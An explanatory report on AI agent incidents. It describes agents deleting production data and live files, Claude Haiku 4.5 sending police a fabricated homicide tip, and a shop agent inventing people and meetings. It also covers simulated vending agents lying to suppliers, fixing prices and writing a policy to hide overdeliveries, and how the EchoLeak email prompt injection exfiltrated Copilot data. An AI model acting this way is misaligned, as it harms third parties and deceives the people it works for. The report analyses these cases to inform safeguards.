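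The last task was to rebuild a test copy of the project. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were from the old copy. The script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for a person to intervene.

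No credential was involved, so a narrower token would have made no difference. The most useful safeguard would have been a separate backup, because the script also damaged the project's local version history and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. A sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects, might have protected the live files, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows unless the user also installs a Linux system. After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. This is a small counterexample to Abdelwahab's claim that agents tend to carry on after a mistake.

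### What a count of incidents can show

Several organisations collect such cases. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists the PocketOS deletion as one incident with three reports, and its *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion as one incident with five. The number of reports reflects press coverage and is a poor measure of harm, since Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data. Entries can also preserve early errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary for the organisation's incident monitor, records the deletion of all backups and significant data loss.

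Individual reports can still show that a type of failure is possible and help engineers find its cause. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described an investigation into "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary directory by redefining the setting that points to the user's home directory, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux did not give a rate for these deletions.

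Calculating how often coding agents delete data would require a count of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, and nobody publishes one. Ten deletions would be alarming in a hundred thousand runs but a remarkable safety record in a billion. The count of deletions is also unreliable. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but a company that loses data has good reasons to keep quiet, and a developer who restores a file from last night's backup has nothing to report. An increase in reported incidents could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists are more interested. Several of the reports involve Claude models, but for the same reason this does not show that those models delete more than others do. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls is closer to a proper denominator, but Anthropic used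 it to estimate how many calls were irreversible, not how many did damage.

### Is this just bad access control?

An engineer could reasonably say that the PocketOS incident has little to do with AI. The company left a token with unrestricted permissions in a file, and its hosting provider deleted production data without asking for confirmation. A faulty script or a careless employee could have done the same damage.

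A Railway customer had made nearly the same mistake eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer describes using the same function to remove one of two conflicting volumes and deleting the one that held the production data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The September deletion also fits the objection, because a cleanup script that follows links into other folders is dangerous no matter who writes it.

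The objection is right about the remedies. Tokens with narrower permissions, delayed deletion and offsite backups protect against people and scripts as well as agents, and Railway needed no advance in AI research to repair its system. But the objection does not account for how an unused permission comes to be used. A deployment script that receives the wrong credentials stops with an error message, because nobody has programmed it to search the disk for others. If only such scripts had run on Crane's machine, the token might have stayed in its file for years without doing harm. An employee might look for another token, but would probably know that production and staging are different. Abdelwahab says agents often do not know this.

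When a missing permission blocks an agent, it can try other routes, including any credential it can find, so previously unused permissions can come into use. The September case was similar, but involved no credential. The existing script did not work, so the agent wrote one that could delete far more.

Such behaviour can matter even if it is rare. If an agent misused a stray credential once in 10,000 runs, a company that started 100 runs on each of 250 working days would have 25,000 runs a year, and its chance of at least one misuse would be 1 − 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. This rate is invented. Nobody has measured the real one or compared it with the rate for employees doing the same work. Crane is also the only source for the claim that the PocketOS agent went looking for a token. The cases therefore support the claim that agents find and use forgotten permissions in a way that scripts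 do not, but they are not enough to estimate how much more often this leads to harm.

A company deciding what an agent may do has to check every credential the agent can read, as well as the permissions somebody chose to give it, because those credentials are also part of its action space. At PocketOS, the agent was able to delete the production database as soon as it could read the file containing the token.

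## A web-browsing test sends police a false murder tip

In July 2026, during an automated test on live web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Unlike PocketOS, which lost data through an agent it had chosen to use, the people affected had no part in running the agent. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

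### An invented witness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as a small, fast model that is particularly effective at coding and using a computer. In the test, the agent had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which Philadelphia police launched to gather tips about open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The page mentioned an unsolved killing and included a tip form.

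The agent filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the agent claimed that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of a perpetrator. The agent also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

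The tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July and never reached a detective. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

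Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The police say the company notified them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The two sides met on 8 October, so the police may be giving the date of the first notice and Anthropic the date of the fuller account. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

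The report groups the tip with other cases of agents submitting sensitive forms. Its other three categories are running commands on outside servers, accessing restricted or paid data, and getting around limits on the agent's own web tool.

### What the instructions left open

The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, as quoted by ABC News.

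The tip complied with most of this list. The form required no login, account or payment. The agent left the personal fields blank, which was consistent with the rule on personal data but also meant the police could not have contacted the supposed witness to check the story. Only the word "destructive" might have covered the tip. A programmer would probably take it to mean deleting or damaging something, but a detective might well apply it to a false lead.

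The task also encouraged the agent to act, because it had to do something on each page, and filling in the form is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form. A person usually sets an agent's goal, but here the agent chose its own immediate goal because Anthropic had asked it to invent tasks. The list of forbidden acts therefore had to cover whatever the agent might decide to do, as well as how it might do it.

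No one chose the page, either. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), guidance published five weeks after the disclosure, explains that a safety evaluation tests whether a model did the right thing given a specific input. A tester who picks the inputs can look at each page and consider what could go wrong on it. When pages are selected at random, a large enough test will include even rare ones. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a form through which a false statement could do harm. A test that visited 20,000 pages would reach about two such pages, and its designers would not know which ones they were.

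Anthropic thinks the agent was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says further analysis may change its view. The explanation is plausible, since the agent had nothing to gain from a false tip. It also helps explain why good results on another safety test did not prevent the incident. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail. A model can pass that test and still fail to consider that real people read what it types into a form.

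Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The police tip does not fit this description well, because no restriction blocked the agent and it completed the task as given. Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but teaching a model to stop when blocked would not obviously have prevented the tip.

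### Three ways to set limits

Anthropic gave the agent a list of forbidden acts, but could instead have given it a list of permitted acts or a general standard such as "affect no third party". Each approach would have applied differently to the police form.

| Limit | Would it have stopped the tip? | What it could miss | What it could needlessly block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts, as Anthropic listed them | No | Any harmful act not on the list | Harmless logins, such as to a demonstration account |
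| The same list plus "submit no forms" | Yes | Votes, "like" buttons, messages in a chat window | Searches within a site |
| Permitted acts only: read, follow links, search | Yes | Links that change something when opened | Calculators, quizzes, practice with forms |
| General standard: affect no third party | Only if the agent recognised that people might act on the tip | Effects the agent does not foresee | Taken literally, every page visit, since each uses somebody's server |

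A list of forbidden acts allows everything its writers did not foresee. They can add a rule after each surprise, but it is hard to give the new rule the right scope. A ban on submitting any form would be too broad, because a search box is often a form, and searching is among the safest things an agent can do on a site. A ban on submitting police forms would be too narrow, because the agent could still send an invented report to a child-protection office or a hospital.

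A list of permitted acts reverses the default by blocking anything it doesn't name, so an omission deprives the agent of a useful action rather than harming a stranger. This applies the rule of least privilege to behaviour. Ordinary software can enforce part of the list without relying on the model's judgement. Web browsers normally use one kind of request to fetch a page and another to send data, so a filter could let through only the first kind. The filter would make some mistakes, because some sites use the second kind for searches and a few change their records when a visitor opens a link.

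A list of permitted actions would severely limit a test like this one. The agent had to come up with tasks for pages that nobody had seen, so the designers could not know which actions would be useful. If they had allowed only reading and searching, they would have learned little about how the agent handles forms. If they had added "fill in contact forms" for variety, that might have covered the police form too. What a list permits therefore still depends on how broadly it describes each action.

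A general standard, read sensibly, could have ruled out the tip and still let the agent use harmless forms, even if nobody had thought about police forms beforehand. The earlier cases give mixed evidence on how well such wording works. In the airline test, a rule about the outcome stopped the agent from using loopholes to change a flight, but at PocketOS, a broad rule against guessing did not prevent the deletion. One difference is that the airline rule named a specific outcome, which the agent could recognise from the bookings. To apply "affect no third party", an agent has to work out who will receive what it submits on a web page. If Anthropic's explanation is right and the agent was only producing sample content, it might have sent the tip even under this standard.

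These methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, Anthropic could let an agent fill in any form it finds but use software to block submission except on sites a person has approved. The test would still measure how well the agent handles forms, but no invented text would reach a stranger. A general standard could then guide the agent in cases the software does not recognise.

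The block should be in the software because an instruction may not be enough. The Associated Press report in Fortune mentions a second case, in which a Claude model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. If its instructions told it to stop there, they were worded adequately and the model did not follow them.

### Minimal impact, late detection

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. The false tip supports this assessment, since no detective saw it, it accused nobody by name, and the police found no sign that the agent had breached their systems.

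The tip had little impact because it ended up in spam at the police department, an outcome Anthropic did not control. The empty contact fields may have made the message look like spam, but an anonymous witness might leave them empty too. If the tip had gone through, detectives could have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist. In their statement, the police also said that the absence of a breach does not make it less serious to present fabricated information as if it came from a person who knew about a homicide. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) likewise describes the model as having posed as such a person.

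Late detection was arguably a more serious failure than submitting the form, because the harm the tip could do depended on how soon somebody corrected it. If Anthropic had noticed the next morning, it could have told the police to ignore the tip before anyone was likely to act on it. The tip stood uncorrected for 81 days, counting to the date the police were notified. The delay would have been just as long if the police had taken the tip seriously.

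Anthropic knew about the submission for the last nine of those days. The company says it shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review. It may have needed the review to establish exactly what the agent had done, but the police did not need a complete explanation to disregard the tip.

The false tip was hard to detect partly because a successful form submission looks to the operator like a completed task, whereas Crane saw at once that his database was gone. Anthropic was also looking for other problems. On 23 July, five days after the tip, it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for sandbox escapes by unreleased models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been out for months, and submitting a form on a page reached during a task is not a sandbox escape.

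The police had the message but could not tell that an AI model had written it. The same would be true of most organisations that receive text through a public form, so they depend on whoever runs the agent to find and report the problem. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement from Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, who welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it underscored the need for independent verification. Laws such as the EU AI Act require companies to report some serious incidents, but companies can only report incidents they have noticed.

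### Cutting off the live internet

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) describes the condition as guaranteeing control of its agents, which would be much harder to meet because monitoring could detect every false tip within a minute without preventing any from being sent.

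Anthropic has also built software that blocked all the reported cases in testing. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the software would block behaviour nobody has seen yet. The company acknowledges that training alone is not enough to prevent such actions, at least in the short term.

Removing the internet connection is the most dependable of these measures because it limits what the agent can reach and does not rely on how a model interprets its instructions. But it applies only to evaluations. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the behaviour occurred while Anthropic was using its models internally, outside any test. The company is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

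Offline tests also have a drawback. Copies of websites lack the variety of the live web, where customers' agents continue to operate, so the results are a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave there. Testers could copy a police tip form and check whether an agent submits it, but only if they thought to include one.

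## An AI shopkeeper over weeks and months

Every page in the web-browsing test was a new task, but an agent that runs a business has to deal with the effects of its earlier prices, promises and mistakes. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices on the checkout system and messaged customers, who were Anthropic staff, on Slack. It could also search the web, send emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount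 of text a model can process at once.

The agent had less reach than this list suggests. Its email tool could not send real emails. Andon Labs played the part of the wholesalers without telling the agent, and its staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. A bad order could waste the shop's money but not commit an outside company to anything.

### The first month

The agent's costliest mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal. Others soon wanted metal objects too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought a large number to sell at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

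Employees also talked the agent into discounts, and many others then used those discounts to get their own prices cut. The agent gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. At one point it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. At that discount, the shop would lose 15 cents on an item it bought for $2.40 and priced at $3.00, instead of earning 60 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

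The agent also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, which was potentially worse than setting a bad price because customers could have lost their own money.

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed it had signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes,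 it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

The agent used the date, April 1, to explain away the episode. Its notes recorded a meeting at which the security team had supposedly told it that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. The agent repeated this explanation to staff and then went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. The set-up had misled the agent in some ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody has shown that this caused the episode.

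The agent did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service at a customer's suggestion, and refused requests for harmful items. Anthropic still concluded that it would not hire the agent, and attributed many of the mistakes to missing tools and to training that made the model too willing to please.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with combined sales of more than $14,000. None of them had made a meaningful profit either, although the company's staff intervened regularly.

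### Better tools and a poor manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing the shop, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the results up to that December. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now look up customers' past orders, see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase.

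Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most effective changes. The agent had to research the cost and delivery time of a new product before making an offer. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the shop could keep its promises.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, served as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop an item's full price. Seymour Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same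 underlying model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and was a poor check on them.

Staff still found ways to mislead the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to proceed until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also mistook a vote on the manager's name for a vote on who should hold the post, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. People had to step in to restore the intended manager.

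It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools, instructions and procedures changed at the same time. Anthropic also reports that the staff who were its customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved.

In November 2025 the agent began a three-week trial with new customers, in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. It started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Within days the journalists had persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", the newspaper's reporter writes in an article republished by To Vima. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so presumably somebody approved the purchase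 or had raised the limit. The trial covered both the original set-up and the improved one. Anthropic intended it as a test with hostile customers, so it is better evidence of what determined people can get from such an agent than of how the agent would do with ordinary shoppers.

### Vending-Bench: the same business in simulation

Nobody can rerun a real shop's month with a different model or see whether another run would have gone better, but Andon Labs had already built a simulation that allows both. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

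Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, an OpenAI model, made a profit in most runs. But results varied greatly between runs of the same model, and every model had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. Some went into what the researchers called "meltdown" loops, where they pursued something irrelevant to the business, and they rarely recovered.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the agent failed and when its context window, which holds its memory of earlier events, filled up. They concluded that limited memory was probably not the cause. But even a memory with space left can contain a false statement, such as a record of a delivery that never arrived, and the agent may base its next decisions on it.

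Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the simulated market harder, using lessons from the company's real machines. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and tries to have as much money as possible after a simulated year. The run stops early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

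The table shows the results and behavioral findings for five of the models compared in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Andon Labs averages each model's results over five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
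| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price-fixing, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The best agents now run the simulated business for a whole year and multiply their starting money about thirtyfold. The leaderboard shows no decline in how steadily the top models use their tools over the year, so the collapses of early 2025 are a poor guide to what these models can do. Results still vary between runs. The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 5 a margin of $2,094 either way, more than three times the gap between its average and Grok 4.7's. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, so the agents also have room to improve.

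### When the agent is competent enough to cheat

As the agents became better at running the business, how they conducted it became a more prominent problem. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat all its rivals in early 2026 while avoiding refunds and coordinating prices with competitors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

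In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test, competing agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 began coordinating prices there, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5, released later, considered collusion about thirty times but never took part.

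Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. In another run, a supplier refused to give it a discount, and it told a competing supplier that the discounted price was the first supplier's actual price. The competitor matched that price, which saved money, and under the model's instructions only the bank balance counted.

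These results do not show how often the same models would fix prices in a real market. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes that a model may excuse misconduct if it does not think its actions affect real people. Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel as risky and "probably against the rules", apparently because it expected a penalty, not because it objected to price-fixing.

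Success in the simulation has also not carried over reliably to real businesses. Within a year of the first office shop, the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of a café in Stockholm after two weeks. But by September, Andon Labs' store in San Francisco was losing money quickly and had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

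*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest test, in which three leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a debit card and no human help. These agents had far wider access than the office shopkeeper, which could not send a real email. All 15 businesses lost money. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a total loss of about $2,740. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. But 77 hours is little time to find customers and recover the cost of advertising, so the test is better evidence about starting a business than about running one for months.

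### What 99 per cent reliability means over a long run

A common argument against leaving agents alone for long periods is that small errors compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a task takes 100 steps. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would be about 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. It also assumes that the agent cannot recover.

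Neither assumption fits a shop well. If errors are not independent, the same average accuracy per step can produce a very different success rate. For example, if one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the other 99 had no errors, the agent would still get 99 per cent of steps right, but 99 per cent of runs would succeed. The meltdown loops resemble the bad run, since one error led to many more.

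Recovery makes an even larger difference. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. Over longer periods it is more useful to ask how much of the time the agent is on course. Let e be the chance that a step takes it off course, and r the chance that a later step brings it back. Over a long run, the share of steps spent on course approaches

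r / (r + e)

An agent with e at 1 per cent and r at 20 per cent is on course about 95 per cent of the time, however long it runs. If r is only 0.1 per cent, the share falls to about 9 per cent, because the agent makes errors just as often but rarely corrects them.

If only half of the 3,000 messages in a short Vending-Bench 2 run were steps by the agent, and each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, about one run in 3.5 million would reach the end of the year. The leading models finish routinely, so they must either make far fewer serious errors than this or recover from most of them. Many errors in a shop can be corrected. For example, an agent that overprices a drink can lower the price the next day. The deletion at PocketOS was much harder to recover from.

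The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to whole tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and h, the half-life, is the task length at which that chance is one half (METR's 50 per cent time horizon). An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would complete a quarter of 80-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes.

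Later results fit this simple version poorly. If chance alone decided the outcome at h, an agent would succeed in all of six attempts on only 1 in 64 tasks of that length. In METR's tests GPT-5 did so on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so much of the risk depends on the particular task. Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard, whereas at a constant failure rate an agent that completed 95 per cent of the shorter tasks would complete only about 46 per cent of the longer ones.

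The half-life is still a useful warning that a 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to tasks that must almost always succeed. It is less useful for a shop, because running one has no final step at which somebody can mark the work right or wrong. A shop can also get worse even if the agent's error rate per step does not rise.

### What changes between day one and day sixty

Some changes happen whether or not an agent is present. A supplier closes, costs rise, or hot weather increases demand for cold drinks. A price that was sensible on the first day may then lose money, even if the agent follows the same rule. Vending-Bench 2 includes such changes, so a simulated year is a much better test of how an agent handles them than a simulated day.

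People also adapt to the agent. Anthropic's staff learned that it gave discounts when pressed, and they told one another. When that became harder or less fun, they moved on to onion contracts and disputed elections. By day 60, a customer knows what worked earlier. Neither testers who each meet the agent once nor simulated customers with fixed behaviour can reproduce this. People can adapt without bad intentions, although some deliberately write text to manipulate an agent.

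The agent's accumulated notes can change its behaviour too, even if the world and the customers stay the same. In the notation introduced for the booking agent, its action is aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ). The model π is the same on day sixty as on day one, and a customer may send the same request oₜ. But the memory mₜ contains two months of prices, promises and mistakes, so the action may differ.

In the simulation, suppliers sometimes sent Grok 4.7 the same shipment twice, and it wrote a policy in its notes to hide this from them. A written policy can affect every later case, rather than just one supplier, without the agent having to consider the question again. The note about the invented April Fool's meeting was false, but its result was more convenient because the agent stopped claiming to be a person.

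| What changes | Example | A test that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A trusted supplier closes | Alter the simulated market partway through a long run |
| The people | Customers ask for a discount that a colleague received | Let the same testers return over several weeks |
| The agent's notes | A one-off concealment becomes a policy | Send the same request to one copy with the old notes and another with none |

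The last of these tests needs many copies, because a language model can give different answers to the same request even with identical notes. Neither of Anthropic's reports describes such a comparison, so the evidence that notes changed the shopkeeper's behaviour comes from watching one shop, where the customers and tools were also changing.

A test on day one examines the agent with empty notes, new customers and current prices, all of which can change by day sixty. Any rule that approves a system once for a stated purpose has the same problem. Repeating the test later helps only if the tester includes the agent's current notes, because a fresh copy would just pass the original test again. Deleting the notes would bring the shopkeeper closer to the version that was tested, but would also erase its record of which customers had already paid.

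## Hidden instructions in an email: the EchoLeak flaw

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and named it EchoLeak. One email from a stranger could have made Copilot leak its user's private data.

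### What one email could have obtained

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching that person's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, and passing whatever looks relevant to a language model. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), an attacker could have obtained anything Copilot passed to the model, as well as the earlier conversation. Only employees could use Copilot, but an outsider could put text in a mailbox it searched by emailing an employee.

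Security researchers call such a flaw "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open a link or an attachment, though the victim did have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that in Aim's demonstration the victim asked Copilot about a subject that the attacker's email mentioned, whereas Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes the assistant as scanning email in the background. In the demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the model followed the email's instructions. The software displaying the answer then automatically contacted an outside address, and that request carried the data out. The answer did not mention the email, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

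*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot could not send emails by itself. A list of its tools would therefore have shown no obvious way for data to leave. To find out what an agent can reach, a company also has to examine the software that handles the model's output.

### From report to repair

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, discovered related problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had taken unusually long, partly because the flaw was so new that it took time to involve and educate the right teams.

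Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers, and Aim knows of none. The exploit that Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls "real-world" was therefore a demonstration by researchers against a real product. It was not the first of its kind. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen earlier cases of data theft by prompt injection in commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks required the user to point the assistant at the malicious material, or could extract only limited data.

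Customers would have found it hard to check for themselves whether anyone had used such a flaw. In ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's research agent, the data left from the provider's servers, so the transfer might never have appeared in the victim's security records. The ShadowLeak attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

### One stream of text

In the notation used for the booking agent, aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ), the user's request is in the memory mₜ and a new email arrives as the observation oₜ. The formula separates the two, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV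 in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow that instruction.

Developers can label outside material as data and train models to give priority to the user's instructions. Both make attacks harder. But training only makes a model more likely to treat labeled text as data, and an attacker can look for wording that gets the model to follow instructions in that text anyway.

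Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. Suppose an airline's website looks up bookings by surname. If the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command, a visitor can type something that changes the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?`

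They send the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it still treats a surname that looks like a command as a surname. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led programmers to adopt safer methods.

A language model has no such gap to fill, and a mail assistant could not easily use one. Suppose a user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's messages, and one says "please send me the March invoice". The assistant should probably send it if the message is from a colleague, but not if the same words come from a stranger. The right response depends on the sender's authority, which the user may never have spelled out. The assistant is also useful because what it reads can change what it does.

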